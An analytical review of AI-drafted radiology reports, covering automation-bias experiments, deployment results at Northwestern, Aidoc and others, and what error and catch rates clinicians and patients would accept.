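In the aneurysm study, "correct" means the reader gave the lowest suspicion rating. Each of Matsumoto's figures comes from only 12 X-rays, but reader 2 clearly differed from the other two. This radiologist found eight of the 12 unmarked nodules when reading alone but only two with the AI display, and also accepted most of the false boxes. The other two found slightly more of the unmarked nodules with the display than without it, so an average of all three would hide the failure of reader 2's checking.

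False findings are not always easy to dismiss. Four commercial chest X-ray tools tested in Munich led some radiologists to report more false positives, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. But Alshahrani and Behzad report that in studies of lung nodules, radiologists reduced the AI's false-positive rate from 5.8–27.6% to 2.4–12.6%. If the ends of the two ranges correspond, the radiologists removed a little over half of the false positives.

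Studies of written text don't settle whether omissions are harder to catch. Biro's physicians caught them about as often as factual errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites another study, in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. But a document is easier to check line by line than an X-ray. Omissions could plausibly be harder to catch in imaging, and Taib's results support this, but nobody has properly tested it with draft reports.

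### How wrong advice gets accepted

Anchoring is the tendency to favour an answer one has already seen. In Milan, radiologists made their own assessment before seeing the AI's recommendation, but still changed a correct assessment to match a wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why residents changed their assessments after seeing AI output. Residents sometimes changed a rating because the AI had shown them a finding they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

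Advice from people can have this influence too. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy whichever label it had. That fits Wu's finding that radiologists disagree less with a CT report when they can see it.

Advice can also change where readers look. A Dutch eye-tracking study found that AI support led radiologists to spend more time on suspicious areas of a mammogram and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. In Aachen, readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to areas outside the heart and lungs when they used a form that didn't cover those areas. Novices looked at the X-ray for 28 seconds when writing freely, 17 seconds with a blank form and 9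 seconds with a form containing the AI's entries. The drop from 17 to 9 seconds was not statistically significant, so the form may matter as much as the AI.

Taib and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort". But on cancers the AI had missed, readers' gaze settled on only about 6% fewer points per second (0.44 instead of 0.47), while their sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

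AI also doesn't always shorten the search. Matsumoto's readers took 4.9 seconds longer when the AI's boxes were visible and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lung area. That analysis covered only X-rays on which the box was right, so it can't show how they searched when the AI had missed something.

Persuasive text can make an error harder to reject. In a Seoul study led by Jiyoung Song, 10 readers diagnosed 100 chest cases using a language model's suggestions and explanations. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a case in which the model diagnosed a 50-year-old woman's chest-wall mass as a synovial sarcoma. Its explanation described the CT findings in detail and scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the diagnosis, but the mass was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura.

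Across the study, better explanations were associated with 1.71 times the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. For a reader who would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, that implies accepting 42%. Better explanations also made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions. Song's team rated the model's arguments, not the wording of a report, and a draft usually gives no argument for its findings. The study therefore doesn't establish that fluent prose alone has the same effect.

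Time pressure probably makes all of this worse, but these experiments did not vary it. Matsumoto's reader 2, who followed the boxes most, was also the fastest, taking a median of about 5 seconds on X-rays with a correct box, compared with 13–15 seconds for the others, but one reader is weak evidence. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias increases as advice becomes harder to verify, which is a reason to expect more of it with a long CT report than with a short X-ray report.

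Clinicians may also check drafts less carefully as they become familiar with them. In a study of five radiologists reviewing drafts written by KARA-CXR, the share they approved without revision rose over time, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. The researchers took this as growing confidence in the drafts, but it could also reflect less careful checking.

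### Do the proposed remedies work?

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading the images first "the cheapest available protection", but his own results don't suggest it helps much. Radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of readings when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they had already made their own assessment. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the second counts only readers who gave up a correct answer.

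An initial reading may still help if the radiologist writes it down. If the notes mentioned pneumonia, comparing them with the breathless woman's draft would show that the draft had left it out. But the radiologist would then do most of the work of reporting before opening the draft.

Acosta's pilot highlighted every abnormal statement in the drafts. This should help a reader check false findings, but it can't mark findings the draft omits. Every reader saw the highlighting in every draft, so the pilot can't show whether it made a difference. Readers also take longer when there are more marks to check. In Taib's study, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no visible prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

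In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggests showing readers the AI's confidence. In Song's study, readers used the model's suggestions more successfully when the model was more confident. Showing confidence helps only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system that tells mammogram readers how reliable the AI's interpretation is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, but that figure doesn't show how often readers rejected wrong advice. A draft also can't give a confidence score for a finding it omits.

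**Explanations.** Heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the AI, produced the largest improvement in these studies. In Milan, they reduced the share of wrong recommendations that readers followed from 36.1% to 17.8%. Practice may explain some of the drop, because the heatmap readings came last. The researchers had also altered the AI's recommendations. If the heatmaps still reflected its original assessment, they may have contradicted the altered category and given readers a clue that a real AI error would not.

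An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues was less encouraging. Deliberately biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, and explanations raised it only to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*). Together with Song's findings, this suggests that explanations help when they give the reader something to check in the image, but can do harm when they only make the answer sound convincing.

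**Training and warnings.** *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites research by Bernstein and colleagues to support training radiologists to expect AI errors. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had received training in AI. Warnings can also make readers too distrustful. The Aachen researchers told their readers that the model was a "work in progress", and six of the eight reported little trust in it. The readers then changed many correct entries. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, calls such excessive distrust algorithmic aversion.

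### Experienced readers and unusually frequent errors

Experience gives some protection against accepting the AI's errors. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm study were not affected by false findings that misled their junior colleagues. In Milan, the most experienced radiologists followed 30.0% of the altered recommendations that they saw first, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced, although there were only two radiologists in each group. In Song's study, greater expertise was associated with about half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. But Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them.

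Radiologists can also correctly overrule an AI system. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested a tool on X-rays of children with brittle bones. At least five radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances, and they were right in 76 of them. In most of those 76, they found a fracture that the AI had missed. The analysis leaves out errors that most of the radiologists accepted, so it doesn't give the share of the AI's errors that radiologists catch.

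Radiologists may be easier to sway than many of them believe. Only two of the 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. The experiments give reason to doubt such self-assessments, at least for readers who see the AI's answer before forming their own impression.

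The experiments contained far more AI errors than a good system should make in practice. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main test cases, 30% of Pesapane's and 47% of Taib's. This inflates the total harm, which depends on how often the advice is wrong as well as how often readers follow it:

share of readings spoiled by wrong advice = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that readers follow

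With the Milan figures, that is 30% × 36%, or about 11%. If the AI were wrong in only 3% of cases and readers followed its errors equally often, the result would be about 1%. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, which used a model's natural errors, found a rate between the two. Radiologists wrote impressions for brain MRI reports with and without suggestions from DeepSeek-R1. The suggestions led them to replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 24 of 500 cases (4.8%), and a wrong one with a correct one in 104.

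The catch rate could be higher in practice than in these experiments, because readers in a study have no patient to protect and may follow advice more casually, and because researchers often choose cases that are hard for people too. It could also be lower, because frequent errors keep study readers alert. A radiologist who has signed a hundred good drafts in a row has less reason to search the next image thoroughly, and a test with errors in half the drafts can't measure how well that radiologist would check it.

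## What happens to accuracy and speed when radiologists work from AI drafts?

Radiologists usually finish reports faster when they start from an AI draft. In the largest studies, their signed reports were also at least as accurate on average as reports written without drafts. The drafts in these studies contained the models' own errors, so the studies are closer to daily work than experiments with planted errors. But none has shown what happens to patients whose drafts were wrong.

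### Drafts in daily use at Northwestern

Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois, built its own drafting model and put it into routine use. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The model drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body, using the new images, one earlier examination, the reason for the request and the name of the radiologist who will sign. It produces a draft in about three seconds. A radiologist who wants to use the draft selects a template in the reporting software and edits the text.

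Between November 2023 and April 2024, the researchers collected 11,980 X-rays that radiologists had reported with drafts. They compared these with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported shortly before they began using the model. The mean time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. This 29.4-second difference had a wide margin of error of 21.5 seconds. The researchers estimated a total saving of more than 63 hours, but their averages imply about 98 hours, which fits their estimate of 12 fewer shifts.

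*Generative AI speeds medical image analysis without impacting accuracy* (Freeman, 2025) reports that some radiologists became as much as 40% faster. One of the study's radiologists said it was no exaggeration that the model had doubled his and his colleagues' efficiency. Doubling efficiency would halve the time, a larger gain than even the best individual result, so users' impressions are a poor guide to how much time drafts save.

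Radiologists typically added, removed or replaced 31 words for every 100 in a chest X-ray draft, and 63 for every 100 in drafts for other X-rays. Many of those edits may have been stylistic, so these figures don't measure what share of the drafts' errors radiologists caught.

Other radiologists graded 800 of the signed reports, half of them written with drafts, without knowing who had signed them or which had been written with drafts. The four-point scale ran from disagreement with most of the report to agreement with everything, and separated critical findings from the rest. Grades for accuracy and text quality did not differ significantly between the two groups. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others.

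These results make a large fall in quality unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. If 5% of the reports in each group had a critical error, chance alone could produce a gap of three percentage points between two groups of 400. The graders could also read the signed report, which tends to make reviewers agree with it. The corrections are even weaker evidence because they include only mistakes that someone noticed.

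### The pneumothorax alerts

The Northwestern team also tested whether software could search the drafts for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention. From February to April 2024, the system screened 97,651 X-rays as they came in, but clinicians never saw its alerts.

| Result | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Screened | 97,651 |
| Flagged by the system | 78 |
| Flagged, with a pneumothorax of any kind | 56 |
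| Met the full definition of an urgent, unexpected pneumothorax | 33 |
| Met the full definition and flagged | 24 |

The sensitivity was therefore 24 out of 33, or 72.7%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 85%. The specificity was 99.9%, but a system that never raised an alert would have scored 100%. A more useful result is that the system raised only about one alert a day and most alerts were for a real pneumothorax.

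The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the examination, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the treating doctors. In one case, the preliminary report missed a large pneumothorax, and the emergency department sent the patient home and had to call them back six hours later.

In the nine urgent cases that the system missed, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax, but the radiologist's report described one. These cases are weak evidence that radiologists catch such errors, because the researchers found the 33 cases by searching the radiologists' reports, which would exclude any pneumothorax that both the draft and the radiologist missed. Many of the group's radiologists also didn't have access to the drafts yet.

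### What the lack of randomisation leaves open

The Northwestern researchers did not randomly assign X-rays to be reported with or without a draft, but they had a control group of radiologists who never used the drafts. That group's speed did not change over the same period, so a general speed-up across the hospitals can't explain the result. Removing any one radiologist from the analysis didn't change the result.

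The choice of cases is a harder problem. The "before" group consisted of consecutive X-rays, but radiologists could choose when to use a draft. Suppose a normal X-ray takes 120 seconds to report and an abnormal one takes 260, with or without a draft. If half the X-rays in the first group were abnormal and only 29% in the second, the average would fall from 190 to about 160 seconds even though the drafts saved no time. The mix of body parts was similar in the two groups, but the share of difficult cases could still have differed.

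Selection could also affect the accuracy results. A radiologist who opened a poor draft might have discarded it and dictated the report herself. If such cases weren't counted as written with drafts, the group would be left with the cases in which the draft was good. The study included only radiologists who had used drafts for at least ten X-rays, so it provides little evidence about those who tried the model and gave up.

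Randomly assigning each examination would remove these problems, provided that researchers kept every case in its assigned group whether or not the radiologist used the draft. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a prospective study that randomly assigned 20 radiologists, so enthusiasts could not choose the AI group. With only 20 people, the groups could still differ by chance in skill or speed.

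### Five radiologists and 758 chest X-rays

A reader study can avoid differences in case selection by having the same radiologists report the same images with and without AI drafts. Eun Kyoung Hong, who also led the large acceptability study of an early version of AIRead, had five radiologists report 758 X-rays from a public Spanish collection, first unaided and then with AIRead's drafts. Average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* (2025).

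With AI drafts, sensitivity rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for an abnormal outline of the central chest and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. Two senior chest radiologists graded the reports, and the median grades were 5 out of 5 for agreement and 4.5 for quality both with and without drafts. The distribution of grades still showed a statistically significant improvement, which can happen when most reports were already good and the drafts mainly improved the weaker ones. The sensitivity gains don't show whether the radiologists also reported more abnormalities that weren't there.

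Because the session with drafts always came second, practice may account for part of the time saved. In a similar study of KARA-CXR, radiologists used drafts throughout, and their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds by the end, according to Radiology Business. If practice had the same proportional effect in Hong's study, it alone would have cut reading time from 34.2 seconds to about 26, which is more than half of the total saving.

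The average also doesn't show that one of the five readers, who distrusted the drafts throughout, became slower with them. That reader may have been checking more thoroughly, so a hospital shouldn't assume that its fastest users are its best ones. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, notes that the study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer.

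### Aidoc's First Read study

The largest reported improvement in accuracy comes from Aidoc, a company that sells AI software to hospitals. Its investigational product, First Read, drafts reports of CTs and chest X-rays. In November 2026, Aidoc released preliminary results covering more than 20,000 examinations. Independent specialists graded the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER without knowing which radiologists had used First Read (Imaging Technology News, *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*, 2026).

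| Examination | Measure | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT | Discrepancy likely to be clinically significant | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray | Reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray | Discrepancy likely to be clinically significant | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The rate of significant discrepancies was 45% lower on CT and 31% lower on chest X-ray. With this many examinations, chance is unlikely to explain these differences unless one of the groups was very small. The blinding also limits bias for or against AI.

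The main uncertainty is how examinations were assigned to be read with or without First Read. Aidoc does not appear to have published a protocol or explained the assignment. If radiologists chose when to use First Read, the comparison has the same problem as Northwestern's. If some hospitals used it and others did not, the difference in results could reflect the hospitals' staff or patients.

The grading is also unusual, because about four-fifths of all the disagreements counted as clinically significant, compared with less than a third in Wu's meta-analysis of CT discrepancies. The reviewers may have ignored small differences, or the adapted scale may define significance more broadly. This wouldn't bias the comparison if it applied equally to both groups, but it means other hospitals can't use the 2.4% rate as a target.

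### Radiology Partners and Harrison.ai

Two other developers have released less detailed results. Radiology Partners, a large American radiology company, tested its Mosaic Drafting system with more than 100 radiologists and 95,000 X-rays and head CTs, and announced "up to 52% increased detection rates". Radiologists can detect 52% more of something only if they were missing at least a third of it, so the figure must be for abnormalities they often miss. "Up to" means the gain was smaller for other abnormalities.

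*Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) reports more recent figures from Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies. Across eight million reports, drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays, and detection increased by an average of 40%. Kottler did not explain how the company measured either gain. If the X-ray figure means 31% more reports per hour, each report takes only 24% less time.

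Harrison.ai, which makes the Harrison.Rad models, reports a 49% reduction in reporting time (95% confidence interval 43–54%) from a pilot reader study. In its internal tests on 14 kinds of important finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist missed, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). That is higher than the 13–55% that second human readers recovered in the studies of double reading, but it measures only what the drafts contained, and the patient benefits only if the radiologist believes the draft. The announcement gives no matching figure for abnormalities that the radiologist found alone and the draft left out, which a radiologist working from the draft could miss.

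### Most of the time saved is on apparently normal X-rays

A radiologist who works faster from a draft may be typing less, searching the image less, or both. Less typing is harmless. One way to tell which has changed is to measure the time spent on each.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* covers 18,680 chest X-rays read with or without software that marks abnormalities but writes no text. When the software detected no abnormalities, radiologists took 10.8 seconds with its result visible and 13.1 seconds with it hidden. When it detected any, they took 18.6 seconds with the result visible and 18.4 seconds with it hidden. They therefore saved time only on X-rays that the software classed as normal, which would include any whose abnormalities it had missed.

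Drafts show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, a prospective study, the median time to report a chest X-ray fell from two minutes to 32 seconds with AI assistance. For normal X-rays, it fell to 12 seconds. A normal report needs little editing, so much of this saving is probably genuine. But in those 12 seconds the radiologist has to both search the image and check the text, and if the draft has left out a small tumour, the patient depends mainly on that search to catch it.

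### How an average gain can hide harm

The experiments on wrong advice and the results from Aidoc and Hong can both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. When Taib's mammogram readers could see the AI's output, they missed about twice as many of the cancers it had overlooked as they did without it. The next table uses 1,000 invented CTs to show how a good overall result could hide a similar doubling. The totals were chosen to match First Read's rates of 4.4% and 2.4%.

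| Draft | CTs | Significant errors without drafts | With drafts, scenario A | With drafts, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 36 (3.8%) | 8 (0.8%) | 20 (2.1%) |
| Wrong | 50 | 8 (16%) | 16 (32%) | 4 (8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 44 (4.4%) | 24 (2.4%) | 24 (2.4%) |

In scenario A, radiologists copy the draft's errors twice as often as they would make errors alone. In scenario B, working from drafts makes radiologists more careful, and they make fewer errors than they would alone, even when the draft is wrong. The bottom row is the same in both scenarios, so readers can't tell them apart using First Read's published totals.

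The effect on the average depends on how often the drafts are wrong:

change in error rate = (*q* × *h*) − ((1 − *q*) × *g*)

Let *q* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *h* the rise in radiologists' error rate when the draft is wrong, and *g* the fall in their error rate when it is right. In scenario A, *h* is 16 percentage points and *g* is about 2.9. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the overall error rate falls by two points. If 30% are wrong, as in the Milan experiment, it rises by 2.7 points, even though *h* and *g* are unchanged. Drafts lower the overall error rate only if fewer than about 16% of them are wrong.

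Much of the conflict between the two kinds of study probably arises because the automation-bias experiments contained far more wrong answers than a good product should give.

A hospital might reasonably accept scenario A, since 20 fewer patients have a significant error in their report. But at least eight of the patients who do have an error would have had a correct report from a radiologist working alone. These patients are unlikely to be a random group, because models tend to fail repeatedly on the same rare findings or unfamiliar patients. The overall gain could also disappear if a new scanner or software update made the drafts worse, even if the radiologists' habits stayed the same.

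### The analysis that would reveal it

Researchers need to divide the cases by whether the draft was right, and then compare radiologists' errors with and without drafts inside each group. This takes four steps:

1. Generate a draft for every examination, but show it to the radiologist in only a randomly chosen half.
2. Keep the unedited draft and the signed report.
3. Judge both against a reference standard that neither could have influenced, such as a later CT, a biopsy or a panel that reads the images without seeing either text.
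4. Compare the error rates for right and wrong drafts separately, with omissions and false findings counted apart.

The hidden drafts are essential because cases with wrong drafts are often hard for people as well. A high error rate on those cases doesn't show that the drafts caused the errors unless researchers also know how radiologists do on similar cases without seeing a draft. Northwestern's system already generates drafts in the background and logs them with the signed reports, so the first two steps are practical. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared reports by type of error and by disease and found no significant differences, but neither comparison separates good drafts from bad ones.

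A good model produces few wrong drafts, so such a study has to be large. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 110 wrong drafts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 16% to 32%. If 5% of drafts are wrong, that means 2,200 examinations per group. Northwestern's reviewers graded 400 per group, which might include 20 wrong drafts. First Read's 20,000 examinations should be more than enough if Aidoc kept, or can recreate, the drafts for the cases read without them.

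Reviewing only the cases in which the radiologist changed the draft would take less work, but it would miss the harm in scenario A, where the radiologist left the error in place. Hall reports that Kottler suggests using a language model to compare AI output with final reports, then having radiologists examine samples of both the matching and the conflicting cases. Any errors that the AI output and the final report share would be in the matching cases.

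The comparison should also continue after the first few months. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. As with the rising approval of KARA-CXR's drafts, this drop could reflect either justified trust or less careful checking. Patient mortality did not change, but many wrong reports harm patients without killing them, so this does not settle the question.

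## What error rate would be acceptable in a machine-written report?

People judge AI drafts by at least four standards, often without saying which one they are using. The table applies them to two of the chest X-ray systems whose reports radiologists graded alongside human ones.

| Standard | Who holds it | MAIRA-X | AIRead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts no worse than radiologists' reports, measured in the same way | Researchers who grade both together | Fails: 4.6% critical errors against 3.0% | Passes: 5.3% 3b grades against 13.9% |
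| Drafts better than radiologists' reports | Most clinicians and members of the public in surveys | Fails | Passes |
| No clinically significant invention in any draft | Some patients and clinicians, who expect AI to make no mistakes at all | No separate count | Almost certainly fails if false findings count |
| Signed reports no worse than those written without drafts | Researchers who test radiologists working from drafts | Not tested | Some support from one study with five readers |

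### Matching radiologists on the same test

The case for the first standard is that hospitals already rely on radiologists who make errors, so a draft that is no worse adds no new risk. But a hospital can't take the limit from a published percentage, because radiologists' own rates of serious discrepancy range from 0.6% in Edmonton's peer reviews to 32% when specialists in Massachusetts blindly re-read their own CTs. Instead, the same graders have to judge machine drafts and radiologists' reports on the same examinations.

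A "no worse" standard also needs a margin. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, the gap in critical errors between MAIRA-X and the original reports was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.9. A hospital would approve the model if it accepted three extra faulty drafts per 100, but not if it accepted only one.

The hospital must also decide which radiologists to compare the model with. Brady notes that the threshold for acceptable performance is "somewhat arbitrary" and that, if performance follows a bell curve, about half of radiologists must be below average. A model that matched the average radiologist would therefore do better than many of those the hospital already allows to sign reports.

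### What clinicians and the public say they would accept

Most people surveyed want AI to make fewer errors than humans. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll at a Copenhagen hospital where a new AI tool for knee osteoarthritis had misclassified its first patient. At a staff meeting in February 2022, radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators gave the error rates they would accept from people and from AI for this condition. The answers from 44 of them averaged 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. In an earlier test against experts, the tool had been wrong 13% of the time and human readers 10–14%, so neither would have met the staff's limit for AI.

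The size of that gap is uncertain. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and an 80% error rate from AI. Including that person would narrow the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI.

In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) surveyed random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. They told participants how well people currently perform three tasks, including deciding which patients with chest pain need emergency care, and asked how many mistakes an AI system should be allowed.

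| Per 100 patients of each kind | Nurse's current performance | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Other patients referred unnecessarily | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Physicians and the public both wanted fewer misses and fewer false alarms at once, and their answers on the other two tasks were similar. None of the tasks involved an imaging report, and only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says it is easy to build a system that never misses a serious disease, since it can simply call everyone sick. The public's demand for no missed emergencies therefore makes sense only with a limit on false alarms.

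Specialists who work with images also want AI to meet a high standard. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) polled 632 eye, skin and imaging specialists and trainees in Australia and New Zealand in 2019. It found that 80% wanted AI that supports a specialist's diagnosis to be better than the average specialist, and 64% wanted the same of AI used for screening. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) later found that 52% of 122 Australian dermatologists wanted diagnostic AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, down from 63% of the dermatologists in the 2019 survey.

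Specialists demand more of AI when one of them will be checking it, perhaps because they see little use for advice from a system less expert than they are. That reasoning applies less to draft reports, which can save typing even if they never include a finding the radiologist would have missed.

Chu, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Radiologists’ Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging*, asked radiologists about misses and false alarms separately. Three-quarters wanted software to find at least 90% of pancreatic cancers, although radiologists find 74–96% on CT. Just over half would tolerate fewer than five false alarms for each cancer found. The paper equates this limit with a specificity of 95%, which is correct only if about 1% of the scans show cancer. If 0.1% do, the same specificity would produce more than 50 false alarms for each cancer found.

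People's answers to hypothetical questions can also change once they use the software. NHS staff in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* expected a tool for prioritising chest X-rays to raise too many false alarms, but said they preferred false alarms to missed cancers. After working with the tool, few found the number of false alarms acceptable.

Patients care about accuracy too. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes an American study in which accuracy influenced people's choices more than any other feature of medical AI. But a low error rate would not satisfy everyone. Silverberg reports in the RSNA's *Daily Bulletin* that only 20.4% of Irish radiology patients would accept AI as the sole reader even if it was quicker or more accurate.

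Given these surveys, a hospital may need to hold AI to a stricter standard than people to win trust, but a stricter limit can also harm patients. The Copenhagen staff allowed AI about 60% of the errors they allowed people. If radiologists make significant errors in 3.0% of reports, the same ratio gives AI a limit of 1.8%. Under that limit, a hospital would reject a model with a rate of 2.5%, even though the model would make significant errors in five fewer reports per 1,000 than the hospital's radiologists. A stricter limit is easier to defend as a safety margin for failures that testing has not revealed.

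### How well would radiologists have to check?

Patients depend on the signed report, so a flawed draft may be acceptable if the radiologist corrects it. Acosta and colleagues judged their simulated drafts this way. Patients may agree. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, people with an eye disease cared more about the error rate and having results checked than about whether a person or AI had read the test.

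Suppose MAIRA-X writes 1,000 drafts. At Mayo's initial rate of 4.6%, 46 of them contain a critical error. The radiologist corrects some of the 46 but also introduces a critical error into a few drafts that were right, say five (0.5%). To match the 3.0% rate of the original reports, no more than 30 signed reports can contain a critical error. The five new ones leave room for 25 uncorrected ones, so the radiologist has to fix at least 21 of the 46, or about 46%. In general:

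final = *d*(1 − *c*) + *m*

Here *d* is the share of drafts with a significant error, *c* is the catch rate, and *m* is the share of all reports in which the reviewer turns a correct draft into one with a significant error. If *h* is the radiologists' own error rate, the catch rate needed to match it is:

*c* = 1 − (*h* − *m*) / *d*

The result holds only if the same graders measure *d* and *h*, as they did at Mayo, and the original reports show how the radiologists would perform without drafts. A draft counts as caught only if the radiologist fixes every critical error in it. MAIRA-X averaged 0.06 critical errors per report, or roughly 1.3 per faulty report, so the radiologist would have to catch somewhat more than 46% of individual errors.

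The required catch rate rises from 46% to 77% if we use the rates from the senior radiologists' second review (3.1% for MAIRA-X and 1.2% for the original reports). The next table applies the formula to catch rates from earlier experiments, with *m* still at 0.5%.

| Catch rate | Source | Final rate if 4.6% of drafts are faulty | Final rate if 3.1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Physicians checking text with planted errors, low estimate | 4.0% | 2.8% |
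| 39% | Mammogram readers faced with a commercial system's errors | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| 47% | CT drafts with planted errors, lowest estimate | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 80% | Attending radiologists and residents proofreading text | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Target | Original reports | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Only the 80% catch rate meets both targets, and it comes from a favourable test. According to Imaging Technology News, those readers were specifically tasked with detecting errors and could find many without looking at an image. The other experiments leave real doubt about whether radiologists checking MAIRA-X's drafts would match the original reports.

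The assumed 0.5% for errors added by the reviewer matters just as much. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* offers indirect evidence. Clinicians diagnosed ear images and could change their answers after seeing the AI's. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 mistakes but abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 (2.5% of all assessments), the AI had agreed with the correct first answer. Choosing a diagnosis is different from editing a report, but if *m* were 2.5%, radiologists would need to catch 89% of MAIRA-X's faulty drafts to reach 3.0%. If *m* were above 3.0%, they could not reach that rate even by catching every faulty draft.

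### Better drafts may be checked less well

The formula treats the catch rate as fixed, but that rate may fall as radiologists come to trust the drafts. Radiology Business describes rising approval of KARA-CXR's drafts, and a falling catch rate is one possible explanation. The MAIRA-X researchers did not test for automation bias, but they warn that a radiologist might approve a draft too soon and overlook an omission.

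Suppose a new version of a model halves the rate of faulty drafts from 4.6% to 2.3%.

| Faulty drafts | Catch rate | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 80% | 1.4% |
| 2.3% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 2.3% | 60% | 1.4% |
| 2.3% | 40% | 1.9% |
| 2.3% | 0% | 2.8% |

If the number of faulty drafts halves but the share that radiologists catch falls from 80% to 60%, the error rate in signed reports stays the same. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the error rate rises. The most careful radiologists have the most room for their catch rate to fall. For radiologists who had been catching only 46% of faulty drafts, the halving would lower the error rate even if they stopped correcting errors altogether.

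All the final rates in this example stay below the 3.0% in the original reports. A hospital could therefore meet the standard while its reports got worse, so it should also compare the signed reports from each version with those from the previous version. Less editing could help slightly, because a radiologist who changes fewer drafts has fewer chances to add errors.

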